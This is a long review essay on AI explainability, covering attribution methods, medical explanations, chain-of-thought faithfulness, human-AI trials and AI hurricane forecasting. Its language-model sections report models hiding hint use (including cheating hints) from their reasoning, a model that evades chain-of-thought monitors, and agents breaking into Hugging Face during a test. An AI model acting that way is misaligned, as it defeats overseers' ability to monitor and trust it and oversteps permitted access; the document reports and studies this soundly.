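Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent explanations afterwards. A loan officer may not know why she refused somebody a loan, and a judge may decide what outcome is fair and then search for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest.

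Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, it is enough to know that she is saving for a house, and people don't need an account of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of AI decisions should be of a similar kind. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

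Their position is milder than the charge of a double standard suggests. They support a right to explanation and want strict checks on high-stakes decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. They also concede that a higher standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the argument it opposes to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if this is so, people are mistaken to think opaque AI should be more transparent. That inference is doubtful even if AI and people are equally opaque, because a defendant who cannot learn the reasons for a judge's decision or a program's can complain about both.

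Stated reasons can be useful even when they don't describe how someone reached a decision. Suppose a judge says she refused bail because the defendant had missed two hearings. The next defendant, who has missed none, can ask for bail on that basis, and the judge has to grant it or explain why the case is different. A post hoc explanation of a neural network doesn't commit anyone in this way unless the institution using the network promises to stand by it.

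The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend holding machines to a higher standard of explanation than people. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stability software, which pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. Being told that the software "believed" the aircraft was climbing wouldn't have helped them much. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people are responsible for the design of software, and can change it, in a way that isn't true of human brains.

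They also doubt that every system has reasons like Mary's. A network that recognises dogs may rely on complicated arithmetic on pixel values that doesn't match any belief a person could state. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that people should treat the output of explanation methods as an account of causes rather than reasons, because black boxes lack recognisable concerns and beliefs.

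Günther and Kasirzadeh also concede that design sometimes matters in explaining people's behaviour, since a neurological disorder explains involuntary swearing better than any intention does. They treat the higher standard for machines as a default that could be set aside, for instance if it stopped people from using a powerful opaque system that could lead to a breakthrough. Their air crash example gives their view only limited support. Investigators could find the flaw because engineers had designed the software's logic themselves, so the example shows why investigators need details of the design, but not why every passenger does.

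*Justifiability and AI* (2026) offers a way to avoid the dispute by separating the reasons a decision-maker acted on from the reasons that make a decision good. It concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. On this view, the bank could defend its refusal by showing that the woman's debts were too large for her income, whatever its network had computed, and she could dispute that claim. But if the network had refused her because of where she lived, the justification would hide this, and the bank would have to test for discrimination separately.

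### Two citizens' juries

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, that considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. Each jury had 18 members of the British public, chosen to resemble the population of England in age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment. Over five days, the jurors heard expert witnesses, discussed four scenarios and voted anonymously for one of three systems in each.

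System A was less accurate than human experts but fully explained its decisions. System B was as accurate as the experts and gave a partial explanation, which listed the important factors but not how they affected the decision. System C was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanation.

| Scenario | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
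| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons fit the contrast between the borrower and the cancer patient. For stroke diagnosis, they saw little need for an explanation, since doctors don't normally give one. One juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". For recruitment, they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to do better next time, and they doubted there was a single best person for a job. For criminal justice, they thought an explanation could help offenders reform and help people notice bias.

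van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a rule entitling people to an explanation in all circumstances may not match what the public wants, and that policy should differ between fields. The votes are modest support for this, because they came from only 36 people, and the two juries disagreed about recruitment. Manchester split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose B. The witnesses also differed. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker who supports people after strokes, but in the others they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff. The organisers also built the trade-off into the scenarios, so the jurors couldn't choose a readable model that was just as accurate, as Rudin would have advised.

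In *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, McGrath (2021) interprets the findings as ambivalence, and some of the jurors' other answers fit this. In the kidney scenario, 13 of the 36 thought it at least fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, although only three voted for a system that would provide one.

The votes matter to the argument about results because people who distrust a system may not use it. They matter less to the argument about what people are owed. Even if a majority prefers accuracy to explanations, a patient who wants to know why she didn't get a kidney may still have a claim to an answer.

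### Where the four views part

Much of the disagreement between the four views is about facts that people can investigate. The case for requiring explanations of opaque systems depends on the available explanations being true and useful, which Rudin doubts. The case for relying on testing depends on the tests covering the conditions a system will meet, which is difficult where small differences grow quickly or the world keeps changing. Being able to follow a system's steps matters less when people can check the result without them, as they can with a forced checkmate. Opponents could exploit predictable behaviour even in a system that would otherwise have no need to be unpredictable. People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about what an institution owes those it makes decisions about.

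## Whether the explanations on offer are true and useful

A lender using an opaque model can't look up the reasons for a decision, so it usually runs a separate program that estimates how much each fact about the applicant contributed to the output. Language models produce another kind of explanation, the intermediate reasoning they write before they answer. Both kinds are easy to get but can be false. Readers may also get no help from a true explanation, and sometimes get a lot from one that doesn't match what the system computed.

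### How attribution methods build an account

Attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The best known are LIME and SHAP. Suppose a lender's network gives an applicant a 70% risk of default. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) generates many hypothetical applicants who differ slightly from her, runs the network on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to the applicants who most resemble her. If the risk in this formula rises by three percentage points for each missed payment, LIME reports that figure as the contribution of each missed payment. The method is called local because the formula applies only to people much like her.

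SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. It starts with the model's average output and reveals the applicant's facts one at a time, recording how far each one moves the expected output. The result depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give the formula for the score of fact j:

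Φj = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ j) − v(S) )

n is the number of facts, and the sum runs over every set S of facts other than j. v(S) is the model's average output when the facts in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the population. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before j. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output.

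Two made-up models use only whether an applicant has missed payments and whether she has just started a new job. In this example, the four combinations are equally common among applicants.

| Applicant | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10% | 30% |
| Missed payments only | 40% | 30% |
| New job only | 40% | 30% |
| Both problems | 70% | 70% |

Both models predict an average risk of 40%, and both predict 70% for an applicant with missed payments and a new job. In model A, revealing her missed payments raises the expected risk from 40% to 55%, and revealing her new job raises it to 70%. Each fact adds 15 points in either order. In model B, whichever fact is revealed first raises the risk from 40% to 50%, and the other raises it to 70%. Each fact therefore adds 10 points in one order and 20 in the other, an average of 15. SHAP uses this average, so it attributes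 15 points to each fact in both models.

This matters to her if the bank refuses everyone above 35%. Once the missed payments drop off her record, model B will accept her at 30%, but model A will still refuse her at 40%. Every number in the report is correct, but she still can't tell from it what to do. The problem grows quickly as facts are added. Günther and colleagues point out that for n facts, the scores provide n equations, but there are 2^n − 1 unknown averages. With 20 facts, that makes 20 equations for 1,048,575 unknowns.

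### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues turn this observation into a general test. Someone who knows only what type of model the bank uses considers every possible model of that type that would give the applicant the same output, then discards those that would have received a different explanation. If the remaining models could still give other applicants almost any output, she has learned very little from the explanation.

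To make "almost any way" exact, they use a quantity called Rademacher complexity. Toss a coin for each of n randomly chosen applicants, and write σi = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. For a set F of models,

R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) · Σ σi f(xi) ]

where E is the average over applicants and tosses. The number is high when, for nearly any pattern of tosses, the set contains a model whose outputs match it. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it lowers this number. By this test, the "explanation" that merely repeats the output fails, though it is perfectly faithful.

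SHAP also fails if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but it passes if the tree has a known maximum depth and n is large enough. Explanations that report the slope of the model's output at one point fail for differentiable functions in general, but pass if the slope has a known bound and cannot change too fast.

A simple function shows why slopes mislead. If x is income on a scale from 0 to 1 and the score is x + 0.01·sin(1000x), the score never strays more than 0.01 from a straight line, so for practical purposes it just rises with income. But its slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. In an explanation based on the slope, income would appear to count heavily against one applicant and heavily in favour of another whose income differs by a third of one percent of the scale. LIME would find the true trend if the analyst chose a wide enough range of incomes for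 the invented applicants, and would find the wiggles if the analyst kept their incomes very close to the original applicant's.

An accurate model of a chaotic system has to produce output that rises and falls many times as an input increases, whereas an engineer can design a credit model to avoid this. After ten steps of the logistic map, for example, the result rises and falls 512 times as the starting value goes from 0 to 1. A forecaster who measures the starting value to within one millionth can still predict the result well. But a local explanation of that forecast, such as "a higher starting value gives a higher result", will typically stop being true if the starting value moves by about a thousandth, so it applies to almost nothing except the case at hand.

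Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or the explanation stable. This is too strong, as one of their own results suggests. In an additive model, which scores each fact separately, SHAP recovers exactly how much each fact contributed to a loan applicant's result. The explanation still fails their test if the scoring curves can be arbitrarily jagged, because nothing about other applicants' scores can be inferred from hers. The test measures what an auditor learns about the rest of the model, but an applicant who asks only what counted against her has received a true and complete answer.

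They also suggest that the developer could help both of them by stating how large a region the explanation covers and how much the explanation can change inside that region. "Your missed payments added 15 points" would become "for anyone within these limits, missed payments add between 13 and 17 points". For a large network, this may be hard to establish.

### The argument about medicine

Doctors have argued about these methods more than most people, often over saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a network. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that regulators should not require such explanations. They think the explanations produce "ersatz understanding", because they may have nothing to do with how the black box works. Changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation. After an accident, an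 investigator who relies on an approximate account may look for the cause in the wrong place.

They also think a requirement to explain would push developers towards models that are easy to approximate, which could reduce accuracy in fields such as image recognition and genetics. They would prefer regulators to require clinical trials. But they make an exception for decisions about fairness. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and a system decides who gets one, they would use a readable model from the start and give up some accuracy if necessary.

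*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues, 2021) makes a related argument. As *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports it, attribution methods can be useful for studying a model's behaviour over many cases but not for judging one patient. A doctor who sees a kidney highlighted on a scan can't tell whether the network responded to the shape of the kidney or to something irrelevant in the same place. She has to rely on her own intuition, and will tend to find the highlighted area sensible. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems instead.

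Experiments support much of the criticism. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* found that all seven methods it tested were significantly worse than human experts at marking where the disease was on an X-ray. Other researchers found that some methods produce much the same saliency map for a trained network as for an untrained one, whose outputs are effectively random, so these maps could falsely reassure a doctor.

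Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection about single patients applies mainly to images. An entry in a health record, unlike a pixel, means something by itself. If a method shows that a prediction rested on a patient's weight and blood sugar, a doctor can consider whether that makes sense. They also reject the argument that trials make explanations unnecessary. Trials are slow and expensive, and most drug trials fail, so it would be wasteful to start one for a model that a clinician could have rejected after seeing which facts it relied on. Screening models before a trial is a good use for approximate explanations, because a mistake at this stage wastes some time but doesn't harm a patient.

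The fullest defence of post hoc explanations is *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025). Joshua Hatherley had earlier argued, with other colleagues, for readable medical models. The 2025 paper accepts that post hoc explanations don't reproduce a black box's reasoning, but argues that they can still be useful because scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and people rely on experts who are often wrong about their own reasoning.

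They add that an approximate explanation can give a doctor functional understanding, meaning that she can predict how the output would change if the patient's data changed. In one experiment they cite, explanations improved people's predictions of this kind. That evidence matters more than the comparison with scientific models, because scientists have usually tested their models over the range where they use them, but someone using SHAP on model A or model B above has no tested range to rely on.

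Hatherley and colleagues admit that people can't safely act on a false reason. That is a problem when a lender gives one to a borrower it has refused, so their defence is much stronger for a doctor who wants a second look at a scan than for the borrower.

### What language models leave out of their reasoning

A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. It looks like a much better explanation than a list of scores, because it is in ordinary language and the model produces the answer partly from it. But other computations inside the model also affect the answer, and they need not leave any trace in the text.

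Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers asked two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. Others invited cheating, such as a message telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. They also corrected for changes that would have happened by chance.

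On average across hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. For hints that gave the models an opportunity to cheat, the rates were 20% and 29%. Further training on difficult problems with checkable answers raised Claude's rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so these numbers don't mean that three quarters of the reasoning was false. A hint might lead a model to consider an option more carefully, and the reasons it then writes down might really determine the answer. Such an account is incomplete but true. The paper also warns that a chain of thought can mention a hint that had no influence. Its experiments used small models, with at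 most eight billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the models Anthropic tested.

Lack of space doesn't seem to be the main reason the hints went unmentioned, at least in Claude. Anthropic found that Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out (about 2,060 tokens, which are words or parts of words) than when it mentioned the hint (about 1,440).

Later tests found that how often models acknowledged a hint varied widely between models, and between the reasoning and the final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined openly available reasoning models. Three of them acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 93% to 98% of cases, but in their final answers in at most 5.3%. Someone who reads only the answer, as many users do, would rarely learn about the hint.

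The measurements are also rough. When *Lie to Me* used another language model to judge whether the text acknowledged the hint, the overall rate was 69.7%. A procedure based partly on matching phrases gave 82.6% for the same study. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Anyone reporting a model's "faithfulness rate" should therefore say who or what graded it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes another problem, which other researchers found by examining models' internal activity. Some models had settled on an answer early but kept producing reasoning as though the question were still open.

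### Reading models' reasoning in late 2026

Developers use chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour as well as to explain answers, but such monitoring has become harder with at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect from its reasoning and other records. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The accompanying model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*.

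Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. But a record of reasoning is most useful when a model might be concealing something, so if the record becomes less informative in those cases, good behaviour elsewhere is only partly reassuring. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

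Model design may make this more pressing. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a word. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the method until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard.

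Another approach is to read the model's internal activity directly. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a tool for this at Anthropic, called the Jacobian lens, which they describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the lens measures the average effect of a pattern of internal activity on the model's later outputs across many contexts. From this it identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not they appear in the text. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), locates the representations of these concepts in a band of the model's middle layers.

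An auditor could in principle use such a tool to find a hint that influenced the model's answer but never appeared in its reasoning. Her account would still be incomplete, because most of the model's processing lies outside the representations the tool finds. Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the small part of brain activity that people can report. The tool also relies on average effects, so it could mislead in an unusual case for the same reason that attribution methods do.

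Written reasoning is still useful evidence. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. METR used the agents' recorded reasoning and messages to establish why they had acted. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This would have been hard to tell from their actions alone.

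### What happens when people use explanations

A rough explanation of an AI system is enough for doctors if it helps them catch the system's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians. They read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients they also saw an AI model's prediction, and a randomly chosen group of clinicians saw a saliency map with it.

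The researchers had deliberately biased some of the predictions. One model, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The saliency maps for these predictions highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, so an attentive clinician had a chance to notice that something was wrong. Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
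|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | +2.9 |
| Ordinary prediction with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 |
| Biased prediction with explanation | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' performance by eleven points. The explanations recovered only about two of those points, a difference that could easily have been chance. The margin of error runs from a loss of about three points to a gain of about seven, so a moderate benefit is still possible. But clinicians who saw the explanations still did much worse in the study than clinicians with no AI at all, so a hospital should not count on saliency maps to protect its patients from a biased model.

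*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding explanations made no significant difference. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the system at the task, and to do worse than the system alone when the system was better. This fits the earlier example of the doctor and the 260 disagreements, since people who are worse at a task are presumably also worse at judging when the system is wrong.

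The experiments in that review date from 2020 to 2023, but more recent trials haven't overturned the result. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson et al., 2025) reports a trial in which clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with a model's prediction, and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation. The improvement from the explanation was small enough to be due to chance, and some clinicians did worse with it than with the prediction alone. The average combines these opposite effects, which is a problem for a hospital because it can't tell in advance which of its staff an explanation will harm.

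Fluent written explanations may be riskier than coloured pictures. In a trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from a language model and inserted errors into half the cases for one group (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). That group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received sound advice, although all 44 had taken a course on using AI. No group saw the model's answers without its reasoning, so the trial can't show that the written reasoning caused the doctors' errors. It does suggest that even trained readers don't reliably spot a wrong diagnosis when they read the argument for it.

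Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can encourage people to rely too much on a system, and suggest making users stop and think. A program could require a doctor to record her own diagnosis before it shows its advice, or make her wait 30 seconds. Both measures take time, and a hospital would need to find out whether doctors just learn to type anything and carry on.

### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

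Some experiments have found clear benefits from explanations. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024) tested heatmaps with factory workers inspecting electronic products and radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays. Compared with colleagues who saw only the system's prediction, the workers with heatmaps were 7.7 percentage points more accurate and the radiologists 4.7 points. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

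Heatmaps worked here but did little for Jabbour's clinicians, probably because a defect or a lesion is in one place. If the map highlights a corner of the product and the corner is fine, the worker can see at once that the system is probably wrong. Identifying the cause of a patient's breathing failure requires her history and blood tests as well as her X-ray, so a highlighted patch of lung isn't enough. The participants also differed, since radiologists read X-rays for a living and many of Jabbour's clinicians didn't.

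Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, used mazes to test whether explanations help people reject bad advice. People had to decide which exit a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve themselves. In hard mazes, showing the route to the exit helped people reject bad advice, because following a route takes much less work than finding one. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and often accept advice because checking it is too much trouble. People still do this when the explanation is itself hard to follow.

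*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) goes further and argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. This would account for most of the results above. SHAP scores show a doctor what influenced a model, but she usually can't use them to check whether the patient is ill. If the model instead quotes a passage from the patient's notes, she can look it up in a few seconds.

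An explanation of this kind can be useful without being faithful to how the system reached its answer. The line through the maze works even if the program found the exit by some other method, and a radiologist who checks the area the heatmap highlights and sees a tumour doesn't need to know what the network responded to. Researchers have taught chess grandmasters ideas drawn from an opaque program. Faithfulness matters more to people with questions about the system itself, such as an auditor or a borrower who was refused a loan.

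Practitioners also tend to want reasons from their own field rather than an account of how the software works. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, describe a system that recommends a change of dose and explains it with SHAP scores of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. They argue that a nurse or doctor needs to know why the new dose makes medical sense, and propose that language models write such explanations to suit each reader. Their evidence, a study of six nursing staff and interviews with six AI experts, shows what such people say they want, but not whether such explanations would improve their decisions.

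The danger in this proposal is that a language model can write a plausible medical explanation for a wrong dose as easily as for a right one. Meske and colleagues themselves ask how to keep such explanations faithful and medically valid. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes, which may be safer. A doctor who doubts the recommended dose could enter test results for a healthier kidney. If the dose barely changed, she would have learned something true about the system without having to trust an explanation.

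Nobody can easily check many decisions at the time they are made. A lender can't point to anything on an application that proves the borrower will default, and no highlighted region of a weather map proves that it will rain on Thursday. The forecaster at least finds out on Thursday whether she was right, and can compare thousands of old forecasts with the weather that followed.

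## Whether testing can prove reliability in a chaotic system

The atmosphere is chaotic in the strict sense, and weather forecasters can check their predictions every day against measurements from thousands of places. Since 2025, the US National Hurricane Center has used opaque neural networks to help forecast storms. If testing can show that an opaque model is reliable in any chaotic system, it should be able to do so in weather forecasting.

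### Lorenz's limit

The error-growth formula given earlier implies that a forecaster can always predict further ahead by measuring more accurately, even if each improvement adds little. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may have a limit that better measurements cannot extend. It contains motions of many sizes, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres across, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones. An error about a gust soon spoils the forecast of a shower, and later that of the storm around it.

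Suppose an error takes five days to spread from medium-sized weather patterns to the largest ones, three days to reach the medium-sized ones from the next size down, and, for each smaller size, 60% as long as the step before. The total time is 5 + 3 + 1.8 + 1.08 + ... days, which never exceeds 5/(1 − 0.6), or 12.5 days. Better instruments confine the initial error to smaller motions, but this adds only tiny terms to the end of the series. Meteorologists usually put the real limit at about two weeks, though they still debate it.

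Forecasters never know the exact starting state of the atmosphere, so they run a model many times with slight variations, producing a set of runs called an ensemble. If 15 of 50 runs show rain in London on Thursday, they can forecast a 30% chance of rain. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has the leading physics-based ensemble, in which a supercomputer solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture.

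### How a learned model makes a forecast

GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the weather on a global grid six hours ahead, using the current state and the state six hours earlier. The program feeds each prediction back into the network to make the next one, and 40 such steps make a ten-day forecast. Its developers trained the network without giving it the laws of motion, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions came close to the weather that followed in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

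They measured closeness by squared error, which favours averages. If a town's high is equally likely to be 30 or 40 degrees, a forecast of 35 has the smallest expected squared error, although the high will not be 35. Newer models produce ensembles instead. GenCast, also from DeepMind, turns random noise into a possible state of the weather, so different noise gives different forecasts. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes a version of AIFS, ECMWF's own learned system, trained directly on the score that meteorologists use to judge ensembles.

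DeepMind also built the model that hurricane forecasters follow most closely. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) describe training it on global weather and on records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. At each six-hour step, random numbers slightly alter the network, so every run develops differently, and the model can produce 1,000 runs for one storm. Like most learned models, it still starts from an estimate of the current weather that a physics-based system helps to produce.

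### Scoring an ensemble

One dry day can't show that a 30% chance of rain was wrong, so testers need a way to score probabilities over many days. For quantities such as temperature, they mostly use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For an ensemble of M forecasts x1 to xM and an observed value y, it is

CRPS = (1/M) · Σ |xi − y| − (1/(2M²)) · Σ |xi − xj|

The first sum covers every forecast and the second covers every pair of forecasts, in both orders. A lower score is better.

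Suppose three runs predict 18, 20 and 24 degrees, and the thermometer reads 21. The runs miss by 3, 1 and 3 degrees, an average of 7/3. They differ from each other by 2, 4 and 6 degrees. Counting each pair twice gives a total of 24, and dividing that by 18 gives 4/3. The score is 7/3 − 4/3 = 1.0. A single forecast of 23 has no spread to subtract, so it scores 2, the size of its error.

Subtracting the spread gives forecasters credit for honest uncertainty, but vague forecasts still score poorly. For example, runs of 10, 21 and 32 degrees include the right answer but score about 2.4. In the long run, a forecaster does best by reporting the probabilities she believes. The formula slightly penalizes small ensembles, so some researchers divide by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M², which would lower the first example's score to 0.33.

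### The record so far

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of temperature over land for 2022. Three days ahead, an operational version of GenCast had 17% lower error, measured by CRPS, than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and WeatherNext 2, a later DeepMind model, had 25% lower error. But weather services usually correct physics-based forecasts statistically before issuing them, and a simple correction of this kind lowered the physics ensemble's error by 14%. Compared with the corrected forecasts, WeatherNext 2's error was about 13% lower and GenCast's was 3 or 4% lower.

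The gains are larger for tropical cyclones. Alet and colleagues retrained their model for each test year on data that ended the year before, so the training data included none of the test storms. In 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. This amounts to just over 30 hours of extra warning at the same accuracy.

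DeepMind has also published its forecasts live since June 2025, so nobody could adjust them afterwards. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) reports a preliminary count by Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami. Over 13 Atlantic storms, the average five-day error was 165 nautical miles for DeepMind's model and 360 for the main American physics-based model. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports an evaluation by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center. He found that DeepMind's ensemble beat every other model on both track and strength over the whole season, though not for every storm. Franklin is a co-author of Alet and colleagues' paper, but McNoldy isn't.

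The Hurricane Center has acted on these results. In October 2025, when Hurricane Melissa was still in Category 1, the weakest of five, its forecasters predicted that it would reach Category 5, largely because DeepMind's model did. Melissa struck Jamaica at that strength almost three days later. A year later, physics-based models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would move towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the Center kept its forecasts close to DeepMind's from the start. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle.

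These forecasters are doing roughly what London recommends for medicine. They tested the AI tools before relying on them, according to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026), and they keep checking the results. They also know they are giving up explanations. "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," the meteorologist Michael Lowry says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), and he says the same about forecasts that go wrong. Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science officer, warns against making much of one storm, and Melissa and Isaias are only two trials.

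### Better forecasts from less realistic chaos

A model can forecast well and still misrepresent chaos. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that a learned weather model did not reproduce the butterfly effect, the very fast growth of very small errors on which Lorenz's limit depends. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues confirmed this with other networks in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026). They ran forecasts from nearly identical starting states, then repeated them with differences up to a thousand times smaller. In physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so shrinking them barely extended the forecast range. In the learned models, small differences grew at the same steady exponential rate as large ones. Someone using such a model to estimate how far ahead weather is predictable would wrongly conclude that better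 instruments could push the limit back almost indefinitely.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested the idea on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on the full data reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the slow variables at wide intervals. The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, a learned model. The version with a 24-hour time step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with a one-hour step showed more realistic error growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

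The one-hour version runs 24 times as often, so its errors have more chances to build up. But in the toy atmosphere, networks given only the slow variables mostly kept their unrealistic error growth even at the shortest step, so the number of steps probably isn't the whole explanation.

Requiring realistic error growth would therefore have meant rejecting the better forecasting model. The model's failure to reproduce the butterfly effect doesn't harm forecasts a few days ahead and may even help them. It could matter for forecasts several weeks ahead, where people use the spread between runs to judge how confident to be.

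### Storms stronger than any in training

A model's average score can also stay the same when it loses the ability that matters most. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by retraining FourCastNet, a learned weather model. From the 1979 to 2015 training data, they removed every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre, so this removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained other copies on the full data, and on data with the same number of samples removed at random but the strong storms kept. They tested all the copies on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

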